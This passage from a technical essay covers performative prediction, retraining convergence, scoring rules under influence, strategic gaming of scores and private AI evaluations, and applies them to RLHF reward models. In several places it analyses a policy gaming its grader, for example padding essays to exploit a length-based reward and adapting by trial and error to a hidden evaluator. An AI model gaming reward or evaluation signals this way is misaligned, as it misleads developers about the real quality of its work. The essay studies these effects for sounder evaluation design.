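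$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

and performatively optimal if

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model performs best when all models are compared on the data it causes, whereas an optimal model performs best when each model is evaluated on the data it would cause itself. The forecast 0.4 is stable and the forecast 0 is optimal.

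Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. Learning fits the current data better, and steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose the forecaster in the example switches from 0.4 to 0. On the current data, where the event happens 40% of the time, the error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. But the switch also lowers the event's probability to 20%, which brings the error down to 0.20, so the improvement over 0.24 comes entirely from steering.

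A developer can test whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, refitting, and checking whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to confirm because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out, it depends on how every other model would do on data that nobody has collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because a developer would find no reason in the data to change the model, even if a better one exists.

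When a model predicts a single probability and is scored by squared error, a stable prediction is also a true one, because the best forecast for a coin is its actual chance of heads. A model with limited capacity can be stable without being accurate on each case, as the length grader is when it gives its true scores of 65% and 40%.

### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model under conditions on three quantities.

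- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance $d$, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$ in earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness $s$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point or the model moves by one unit.
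- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. A loss with $\gamma > 0$ is bowl-shaped everywhere, with no flat directions.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/s$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining from any starting point $\theta_0$ approaches it:

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon s}{\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

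To see why, take two models a distance $d$ apart and retrain each on the data it causes. The two datasets differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the average gradients at any given parameters differ by at most $s\varepsilon d$. Each gradient grows by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from its minimum, so the two minima are at most $s\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. If $s\varepsilon/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining always brings models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that with repeated retraining they all converge to a single point.

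In the example, the squared error $(y-p)^2$ has $s = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$, and the sensitivity is 0.5. The theorem therefore gives a factor of 0.5, and the forecast's error exactly halves each round. Starting from 0, the forecast comes within 0.001 of the truth after nine rounds. If the event's probability were $0.04 + 0.9p$, the true forecast would still be 0.4, but coming that close would take 57 rounds.

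Weak reactions also limit the distance between stable and optimal models. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most $L_z$, that distance is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$. In the example, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the gap in loss can be large when reactions are stronger. They identify conditions under which a developer can directly minimise the loss after deployment instead of settling for a stable model.

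### When the reaction is too strong

The election forecast in the previous section, which never settled on 54%, fails the condition because each point of forecast moves the vote by 1.5 points. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail if the loss isn't strongly convex, however weak the reaction is. In their example, the loss is proportional to $y\theta$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$. A positive $\theta$ makes $y$ positive, and the best response to a positive $y$ is $\theta = -1$. This makes $y$ negative, and the best response is then $\theta = 1$. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even though $\theta = 0$ is stable.

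The condition guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so training can still converge when the condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that predicts default from ten features, three of which applicants adjust to look safer. The bank updated its model one gradient step at a time, and none of the reaction strengths tested met the theorem's condition for that method. The model still converged when applicants reacted weakly, but it diverged when they reacted strongly.

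Using older data can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) analyses retraining on data from several past rounds. With two rounds, the bound on how far the model moves is multiplied by $\sqrt{3}/2$, so the guarantee extends to somewhat stronger reactions. The election forecast also settles if the pollster publishes the average of the last two results instead of the latest one. The forecasts then run 60%, 45%, 56%, 59%, 49%, 54%, and eventually settle around 54%.

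When several learners retrain at once, each may change the others' data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) finds a similar cut-off: joint retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if a number computed from all the learners' interactions (the spectral radius of a matrix) is below 1.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* reports a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that, well above the threshold, finding a single stable model can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. The paper avoids this difficulty by letting the developer choose at random among several models. It uses no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over a long run is nearly as low as that of the best single model in hindsight, judged on the same data. A random choice among all the models from such a run is nearly stable, whatever the distribution map. For convex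 losses, ordinary gradient descent reduces the shortfall from exact stability in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

A stable mixture may still consist of bad forecasts. Suppose an event never happens if the forecast is 0.5 or more and always happens otherwise. If the forecaster retrains on the latest outcome, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1. A forecaster that instead publishes the average of all past outcomes approaches 0.5, while the event keeps alternating. No constant forecast would have scored better than 0.5 on that record, but each published forecast misses by about 0.5.

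The number of deployments also matters, because each one requires waiting for the world to react. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number needed for convex losses to roughly $d\log(1/\eta)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\eta$ the permitted shortfall. They also prove that when $\varepsilon s/\gamma$ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. In iterated RLHF, a deployment would be a full round of training a policy against a reward model. Llama 2 had five such rounds and reward models have billions of parameters, so $d\log(1/\eta)$ deployments would be impractical.

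### Retraining towards a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the model's influence to be large but assumes that it acts in a particular way. Let $h(x)$ be the published prediction for case $x$, and suppose the average outcome is

$$a f^*(x) + b\,h(x)$$

where $f^*$ is a stable signal that the model cannot affect, such as the quality of a video, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. If the developer minimises squared error plus a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction, each round of retraining gives

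$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

The predictions converge to $\frac{a}{1+\delta-b}f^*$ if $|b| < 1+\delta$. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge under any amount of feedback.

The limit preserves the direction of the stable signal but not its size. With a penalty $\delta$, the predictions at the limit are no longer true, because the average outcome is $1+\delta$ times the prediction. In the running example, retraining with $\delta = 0.5$ settles on a forecast of 0.2, and the event then happens 30% of the time.

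With strong feedback, truth and a useful ranking can conflict. When $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the only predictions that come true are $-0.1f^*$, which rank the best videos last. With $\delta = 4$, retraining converges to $f^*/30$, which ranks the videos correctly but makes every prediction one-fifth of the actual outcome.

Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining rounds when the feedback has this linear form. In the running example, the first three forecasts are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The second step is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. The probability was 0.2 when the forecast was 0, so 0.2 is the part that doesn't depend on the forecast. Two rounds of retraining are therefore enough to calculate the true forecast, which is $0.2/(1-0.5) = 0.4$.

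If only the ranking matters, the developer can rescale the predictor to a fixed overall size after each round. Its direction then converges to that of $f^*$ for any positive feedback, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. When quality accounts for 10% of the outcome and the model's own influence for 90%, a measure of the angle between the two directions shrinks by at least a tenth per round.

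The same argument covers language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Let $P_t$ be the model's distribution over the next word, or more exactly the next token, and $P^*$ the distribution in real text. If a fraction $w$ of the training data comes from the latest model, perfect retraining gives

$$P_{t+1} = (1-w)P^* + wP_t$$

so the gap between the model and real text shrinks by the factor $w$ each round. With 90% synthetic text, 22 rounds remove about 90% of the gap. With nothing but synthetic text, the model stays where it is. Keeping all the old data slows convergence considerably. If 10% of each new batch is real, the gap eventually shrinks like $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

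These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. Hardt cites experiments in which language models degenerate when trained repeatedly on generated text, and others in which fresh or accumulated real data prevent this degeneration. An evaluator trained partly on human labels and partly on the previous evaluator's labels would follow the same equation, with $P^*$ as the distribution of human labels.

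### Forecasters who optimise their score

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues ask whether any scoring rule would give the true forecast the best score. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score when the report cannot affect the outcome. Squared error is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened.

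When a forecast influences the outcome, no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that the best-scoring forecast is true. For each such rule, the paper constructs a response that has a single true forecast and always changes by less than the forecast does, yet gives some false forecast a better score. If the response is instead a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, then almost surely no forecast strictly between the extremes is both true and best-scoring.

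The running example shows why. If the event's probability stayed fixed at 0.4, moving the forecast slightly away from 0.4 would barely change the expected squared error, because the error is at its minimum there. But raising the forecast by one point also raises the probability by half a point, and each point of probability adds $1-2p = 0.2$ points of expected error. The error therefore rises by 0.1 points for each point of forecast, so the forecaster can reduce it by forecasting slightly below 0.4. This incentive disappears if the forecast has no influence at that point or, under squared error, if the true forecast is exactly 50%.

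The pull can also be away from zero. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on a feature and on the prediction. With suitable numbers, the stable predictor gives the likelier side a 63.3% chance, which matches the real chance. The optimal predictor gives it 70%, which raises the real chance to only 65%. Exaggerating reduces the predictor's expected loss because it makes the coin more predictable.

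Oesterheld and colleagues limit how wrong the best-scoring report can be. Let $f(p)$ be the outcome probabilities that result from the report $p$, now a list of probabilities for $n$ outcomes, and let $L$ be the greatest rate at which the report can move them. For the quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error,

$$\|p - f(p)\| \;\le\; L\,\Big\|p - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\| \;\le\; L\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

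where $\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}$ gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast can differ from the event's real chance by at most $L$ times its distance from 50%. In the example that is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the actual error is 0.2. If $L$ is below 1, the best report also lies within $\frac{L}{1-L}$ times its distance from 50% of the true forecast, which here allows a gap of 0.5 against an actual gap of 0.4.

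The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the event. If the event's probability were $0.3 + 0.25p$, where $p$ is the forecast, the true forecast would still be 40%, but the best-scoring one would be 35%, which would make the actual probability 38.75%. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

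For two outcomes, a scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small if the designer knows an upper limit on $L$. The bound on the error depends on the ratio of the slope of an honest report's expected score to its curvature, and an exponential function keeps that ratio small everywhere. However, the stakes become very uneven. For $L = 0.5$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the rule penalizes errors near a probability of 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as errors near 1/2, so a model trained on it might learn little about events near 50%. The paper proves that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the tolerance shrinks.

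With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses of a given strength. When influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to $L$. Adding a penalty to the loss doesn't help here, although it brings stable and optimal models closer together in the theory of Perdomo and colleagues. A penalised score is no longer proper, so it would reward false reports even from a forecaster with no influence.

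As in the previous section, a bank run may have several true forecasts. In the paper's example they are 10%, 60% and 90%. The squared error is 0.09 for 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. A forecaster choosing among them by squared error would therefore have no reason to prefer 10%, at which the bank probably survives, over 90%.

### Learners that ignore their own influence

The forecaster who published 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 never tried to affect the event. Treutlein and Hudson study this kind of learning, in which the learner improves its prediction while treating the outcome's probability as fixed. Programmers can enforce this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing parameter updates.

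For the running example, the derivative of the expected squared error is 0.1 at every forecast, which always pushes the forecast down to 0. With $q$ held constant, the derivative is

$$2(p-q) = p - 0.4$$

which pushes the forecast up when it is below 0.4 and down when it is above. Below 0.4, the two methods push in opposite directions from the same data.

The general result follows almost directly from the definition of a proper scoring rule. If the learner treats the probability as fixed at $q$, its best report is $q$. It can therefore stay at $p$ only if reporting $p$ makes the probability equal to $p$. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game in which one player picks a prediction to match the other's belief, and the other updates the belief to match the prediction. The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the true predictions.

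Training can fail to reach a true prediction even when every equilibrium is true. Small gradient steps converge to a nearby true prediction if the response's slope there is below 1, even if it is steeply negative. The election pollster can therefore reach the true prediction of 54% by moving the forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest result. Starting at 60%, the forecast moves to 57% and then 55.5%, halving its distance from 54% each time. In the bank-run example, the response has a slope of about 1.2 at the forecast of 60%, so small errors there grow. Full retraining leads from 50% down to 10% and from 70% up to 90%.

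Treutlein and Hudson consider such learners safer than ones that optimise their score, because nothing pushes them toward whichever true prediction is easiest to score well on. The prediction they reach depends on where they started, which may be preferable to deliberate steering but doesn't protect the bank.

Whether training ignores a prediction's influence on the outcome depends on the algorithm. Ordinary supervised learning ignores it, because taking a gradient on observed outcomes has the effect of a stop-gradient. Policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning compare the scores that different predictions received, so they also reward a prediction for changing the outcome in a way that improves its score. Developers can unknowingly reintroduce this incentive if they search over training settings and keep those with the lowest loss over a whole run of deployments, because this favours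 settings whose predictions change outcomes in ways that lower the loss.

### How closely reward models fit the theorems

Ordinary reward-model training resembles the stop-gradient case, because developers fit the model to stored comparisons and the gradient has no term for how the scores will change the next policy. When they collect new comparisons and refit, they are doing repeated retraining, and the distribution map is the policy's training followed by the raters' judgments.

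The length grader from the previous section shows both kinds of learning. With the gradual padding described there, repeated refitting changes the grader's score for long essays from 80% to 60%, then 67%, then 64%, and finally to the true 65%. The score for short essays stays at 40% throughout.

Suppose the developers instead choose the grader with the lowest squared error after the policy has reacted. A grader that gives long essays 65% and short ones 50% has an error of 0.226, compared with 0.230 for the true scores. The smaller gap between its two scores discourages padding, and length is a better guide to quality when essays aren't padded. But its scores are false, since 69% of the long essays and 40% of the short ones are good. Developers could do this unintentionally, for example by selecting among reward models by how accurate each was on the policy it produced.

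The convexity assumption fits reward models poorly, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead assumes that the loss is convex in the predictions. Squared error, for instance, is convex in the prediction even if the network that produces it is complicated. Retraining then converges if the data react weakly enough to changes in the predictions. If the network can only approximate the best predictor, the paper proves for squared error that retraining comes close to a stable predictor, within a distance that depends on the approximation error.

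In exchange, the theorem needs a stricter measure of the reaction, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is infinite if one distribution includes cases that have zero probability under the other. Mofakhami and colleagues show that with earth mover's distance, retraining can oscillate forever no matter how low the sensitivity. In their test on credit data, with a simulated reaction and a network with six hidden units, retraining converged at the settings where the theorem guarantees convergence. The theorem also assumes that each refit finds the best possible network, which nobody can ensure for a large one.

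Reward models come close to violating even these weaker conditions. When two answers' scores differ by $d$, the Bradley-Terry loss has a curvature of $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, which is 0.25 for equal scores and only 0.0066 for a five-point lead. If leads can be that large, the theorem requires the reaction, in the theorem's units, to be below about 0.007. The ideal KL-penalised policy never rules out an answer by giving it a probability of exactly zero. But at $\beta = 0.1$, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores two points lower, it becomes about 500 million times rarer than the other, so in practice new comparisons would never include it.

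If a reward model can represent human judgment exactly, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ in Hardt's equation. Without a penalty, one perfect refit on unlimited data then recovers $f^*$ however strongly the policy reacts, as long as every answer keeps some probability. Real reward models don't meet these conditions, so the strength of the reaction matters.

The basic framework also assumes that the data depend only on the latest model. If developers continue training last round's policy instead of restarting from the reference copy, its outputs also depend on earlier reward models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its guarantee to such histories, again for a random choice among models. From the policy's side, this loop is performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the rewards or the environment that later policies face. Perdomo and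 colleagues note that any policy already determines which states and actions appear in its data, so alternating between collecting data and finding the best policy for it is a form of repeated retraining.

Convergence would not rule out the failure described at the end of the previous section, because the grader that undervalues careful answers is already almost stable.

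## Economic models and a field experiment on gaming a score

When retraining converges, the scores are right for the behaviour they cause, but other scores might have caused better behaviour. Economists have worked out how much this matters when people game a score, as borrowers do when they open and close accounts to raise their credit rating. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a scorer who wants accurate scores should give gameable data less weight than a regression on those data would.

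### How a heavier weight spoils the data

Each agent in their model has two hidden characteristics. The trait $\eta$ is what the scorer wants to know, such as how relevant a website is to a search. The gaming ability $\gamma$ is how readily the agent inflates the evidence. The scorer sees only one number, $x$, and awards the score $\beta x + \beta_0$. (In this section $\beta$ is the weight on the evidence. It is no longer the price of divergence.) The agent chooses $x$ to maximise the score minus the cost of inflating it:

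$$\beta x + \beta_0 - \frac{(x-\eta)^2}{2m\gamma}$$

where $m$ is how easy the evidence is to manipulate for everyone. An extra unit of $x$ always earns $\beta$ and costs $(x-\eta)/(m\gamma)$, so the agent stops at

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

If the weight is zero, every agent shows its true trait. When $m = 1$, an agent with a trait of 1 and no gaming ability shows 1 at a weight of either 0.2 or 1. An agent with a trait of 0 and a gaming ability of 1 shows 0.2 at a weight of 0.2, so the scorer can tell the two apart. At a weight of 1 the second agent also shows 1, and the scorer can no longer tell them apart.

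Gaming makes the score less accurate because agents differ in their ability to game it. If every agent had $\gamma = 1$, each would add the same amount to $x$, and the scorer could subtract it.

Suppose that $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that $m = 1$. The variance of $x$ is then $1+\beta^2$, of which $\beta^2$ comes from gaming. A regression of the trait on these data gives the weight

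$$\hat\beta(\beta) = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}$$

Frankel and Kartik measure the scorer's loss by the average squared difference between score and trait, and split it in two. Some information is lost, because even the best linear estimate from $x$ misses the trait. The scorer may also misuse the information that remains, by choosing a weight other than $\hat\beta$. In this case

$$\underbrace{\frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{(\beta-\hat\beta)^2(1+\beta^2)}_{\text{misuse}} = (1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

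| Weight on the evidence | Lost information | Misuse | Total loss | Regression weight on the resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same score for everyone) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 (committed) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.74 |

A naive scorer fits the rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game the score, when $x$ equalled the trait, and so chooses a weight of 1. Once agents respond, the loss is 1, no better than giving everyone the average score. Repeated refitting moves the weight to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually to the fixed point, where $\beta = 1/(1+\beta^2)$. This is equivalent to $\beta + \beta^3 = 1$, which gives $\beta \approx 0.68$.

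A scorer who takes the agents' reaction into account minimises $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4$ directly. The minimum is at about 0.59, where $\beta + 2\beta^3 = 1$, and the loss there is 9% lower than at the fixed point of 0.68. In the previous section's terms, 0.68 is performatively stable and 0.59 is performatively optimal among linear rules.

The best weight is below the fixed point. Misuse is at its minimum at the fixed point, so lowering the weight slightly barely increases misuse, while steadily recovering information. Going from 0.68 to 0.65 recovers 0.021 of the lost information and adds 0.004 of misuse. For the same reason, the length grader in the previous section became more accurate when the gap between its scores was smaller than the true one.

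### The temptation to correct the score

A scorer who has settled on a weight of 0.59 will see data that support raising it to 0.74, because the scores are too close together. An agent who scores one point above average has a trait that is, on average, 1.26 points above average. If agents kept behaving as they do, the higher weight would cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. But they would game more, and the loss would rise to 0.370. Further refitting would then bring the weight back down to 0.68.

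The scorer therefore has to leave a known error uncorrected, which economists call commitment here. The committed scores are worse calibrated than those at the fixed point, but they distinguish agents better because they correlate more strongly with the trait (0.86, compared with 0.83).

Competition makes it hard for a bank to commit to underusing credit data, since a bank that did so on its own would lose out to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as the likely outcome in a market with many banks. They also cite models in which a policymaker learns from market prices while traders anticipate the intervention. Underusing the information can help in those models too.

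When trait and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the committed weight is at least 79% of the fixed-point weight. Commitment matters far more when the agents with the least of the trait game the most, as when the worst sellers buy the most fake reviews. Suppose trait and gaming ability have equal variances and a correlation near −1, and $m$ is just above 1/4. The only fixed point then has a weight near 4, at which the bad sellers' fake reviews cancel almost all of the difference in quality, so the ratings carry almost no information. The committed weight is near 2, at which gaming halves the differences between sellers' ratings and the weight doubles them again. Frankel and Kartik show that in this limit the fixed point is about as bad as ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

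Developers of language models already flatten scores when they use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to a reference model. Doubling the penalty coefficient has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving every reward. But the penalty flattens the rewards for length and accuracy equally, whereas Frankel and Kartik's reasoning suggests flattening a score most where it depends on features that are easy to manipulate.

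Unlike a bank, a developer can train the policy on one set of scores and judge the result with another. A bank can't separate the two because the borrower wants the loan, so the bank's decision is also the borrower's incentive. In the example, the developer would train with a weight of 0.59 and then estimate quality with a weight of 0.74. This avoids the misuse without provoking more gaming, as long as the second estimate never becomes a training target.

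### When gaming reveals the trait

In some settings, scores can be fully accurate even when agents adapt fully to them. Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signalling gives a condition for this: agents with more of the trait must find it easier to produce additional evidence. Frankel and Kartik note that when this holds, and the scorer wants to give higher scores to agents with more of the trait, there is a fixed point at which every score is exactly right, so commitment can't improve accuracy.

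For example, suppose that nobody produces evidence without a reward, and that producing an amount $x$ takes an agent with trait $\theta$ effort $x^2/(2\theta)$. If the score equals $x$, an extra unit earns 1 and takes $x/\theta$ more effort, so every agent stops at $x = \theta$. The score then equals the trait exactly, even though agents produce all the evidence to raise their scores. Without the reward, they would produce no evidence, and the scorer would have no information about $\theta$.

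Retraining may still never reach this fixed point. At a weight of 0.5, agents show half their trait, so the refitted weight is 2. Agents then show twice their trait, and the next refit brings the weight back to 0.5.

Unlike the agents in Frankel and Kartik's main case, these agents have only one hidden characteristic, so a high $x$ can't come from a low-quality agent who happens to be good at gaming. A bad essay is about as easy to pad as a good one, so a grader that rewards length is far from meeting Spence's condition. A grader that rewards calculations a program can check probably comes closer, because such calculations are easier to produce when the answer is correct.

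The case for a flatter score also assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the scorer. But a college may value the ability to study for a test, since it could predict success in later courses. Frankel and Kartik let the scorer estimate a weighted average of gaming ability and the characteristic the score is meant to measure. If the two characteristics are uncorrelated and $m = 1$, the best weight on the evidence is above the fixed point when gaming ability makes up more than 38% of that average.

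The scorer may also value the effort itself, which again favours a heavier weight. This matters for AI training because the developer wants the policy to respond to the score by writing better answers, and a flatter score rewards that improvement less. In Frankel and Kartik's main model the trait never changes, so the model covers only the part of a policy's response that raises scores without raising quality.

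The analysis also restricts the scorer to linear rules. In slides from 2020, Frankel and Kartik say that nonlinear rules would typically do better, but defend linear ones as simpler and easier to commit to. If the two characteristics are jointly normal, the linear fixed point remains a fixed point even when the scorer may use any rule. The 9% improvement in the example may therefore understate what commitment could achieve.

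### A field experiment in Kenya

Computer scientists call the yes-or-no version of the problem strategic classification. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose natural credit score is at least 600, and every applicant can and will add up to 50 points to get a loan. A cut-off of 650 then selects exactly the right people. If some applicants can add 20 points and others 80, no cut-off can do this. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) summarises the early theory. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and three co-authors showed that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but gave an efficient method for certain manipulation costs.

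Björkegren and colleagues then tested such rules on people, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They recruited 1,557 phone owners in Nairobi and built a smartphone app like those of digital lenders, who decide on loans partly from how applicants use their phones. These lenders already face gaming. According to a 2015 press report, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

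The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen amount for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Payment affected the number of texts participants sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

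The team used these data to build two kinds of linear rule for guessing personal characteristics, such as income or performance on an intelligence test. For the standard rule, they used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and assumed that people would keep using their phones as before. For the robust rule, they chose weights that would be accurate after people had reacted, given the estimated cost of changing each behaviour. Each rule used at most three behaviours.

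The robust rule for income is flatter than the standard one, as Frankel and Kartik's argument implies. The standard rule added 0.63 cents to the payment for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by 13%, to 0.54 cents, and the weight on texts sent by 73%, to 0.11 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

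In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic, the rule, and whether the participant saw the rule's weights. They compared each payment with what the participant should have received given their actual characteristics. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics.

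| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour without incentives | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentives, weights kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentives, weights disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the weights were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). Both disclosed rules had higher error than the standard rule with secret weights, by 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the robust one.

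The result for income alone was not significant (p = 0.495). Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so there was little information to protect from gaming. The pooled result may also overstate the usual benefit. Björkegren and colleagues say in a 2026 appendix that they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough for them, which favours cases where gaming matters.

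Their model of behaviour helped improve the rule but did not predict its errors exactly. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. They suggest the method works mainly by avoiding weights that would encourage heavy gaming, so rough estimates of the costs may be enough.

The field experiment compared a rule that anticipates gaming with one that ignores it. It did not compare a committed rule with the fixed point, and the evidence on retraining comes from simulations. In those that used the Kenyan estimates, about four rounds of retraining brought the standard rule close to the robust one, but the standard rule's accuracy then declined. For intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before retraining.

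In an artificial example with three behaviours, retraining never settled. The standard rule's squared error on the latest training data stayed below 2, but its error after deployment alternated between about 4,200 and 1,500 in the early rounds. The robust rule's error after deployment was 6.9. A developer looking only at the fit to the training data would have preferred the standard rule in every round.

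Gaming can also improve accuracy. The 2026 appendix simulates a case like Spence's, in which people who find gaming easy also have more of the characteristic that the rule predicts. Even the standard rule then becomes more accurate when people react, and the robust rule puts more weight on the gamed behaviours.

The standard rule had a smaller error when kept secret ($3.78) than the robust rule had when disclosed ($4.13), so secrecy protected the scores more than robust weights did. But participants had only a week to respond to each offer. A policy that receives thousands of scores can adapt by trial and error to what an evaluator rewards, even if the rule is secret, so the disclosed condition is probably the better guide to AI training.

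### Private tests and what the developer expects

Secrecy has another use when the evaluator doesn't know everything worth testing. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who wants a developer to build an AI system that performs well on all the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator knows only some of those tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will score the system, the developer chooses what to train for, and the evaluator then runs the tests.

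If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of the kinds of task that will count, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever this list is incomplete, the developer's best response falls short of what society would want for some possible tasks and priorities. This holds even if no test question leaks, because the developer only needs to know what is on the list.

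Their alternative is to draw a task at random from a private set and score the model on it. The developer's best response is then to maximise average performance over the tasks it thinks might appear, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. These may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator has missed.

Suppose English and Swahili matter equally, but all the evaluator's tests are in English. The developer divides a fixed training effort between the languages, and the score in each language is the square root of that language's share of the effort. At first the developer believes a private test is equally likely to be in either language, as firmly as if it had already seen five tests in each.

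| Tests | Expected chance of an English test | English score | Swahili score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Private, none seen yet | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Private, 10 seen | 75% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Private, 90 seen | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Private testing starts at the best possible average, even though the evaluator has no Swahili tests. As the developer sees more tests, it learns what the evaluator leaves out, and the advantage gradually disappears.

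Truong and colleagues put an upper limit on this damage. If the developer's initial beliefs match society's priorities, then after $n$ observed tests the model falls short of the best possible average by at most

$$\frac{4Bn}{n+N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that exist and $B$ is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. With 400 tasks and four tests a round, the limit is 0.36 $B$ after ten rounds. No shortfall can exceed $B$ anyway, so the formula is uninformative once the developer has seen more than a third as many tests as there are tasks.

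Using fewer tests per round would reveal the tests more slowly but make each score noisier. A score averaged over $k$ tests has a variance of roughly $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of scores across tasks. Going from one test per round to sixteen therefore cuts the typical random error to a quarter but reveals tests sixteen times as fast.

The evaluator can counter leakage by finding gaps in its tests, for instance through users' complaints, and adding tests to fill them. What the developer learns then goes out of date, and the tests move closer to what society cares about. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The tasks drew on eight skills, four of them hidden, and the evaluator began with only the 90 tasks that used none of those four. Without corrections, the developer's model drifted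 steadily away from society's priorities, and it drifted faster when each round revealed more tests. When the evaluator made corrections, the model's shortfall on those priorities rose at first and then fell.

Real evaluators may not correct their tests fast enough. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests make it harder for outsiders to check the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models played some of the strategic actors. In that simulation, private tests narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

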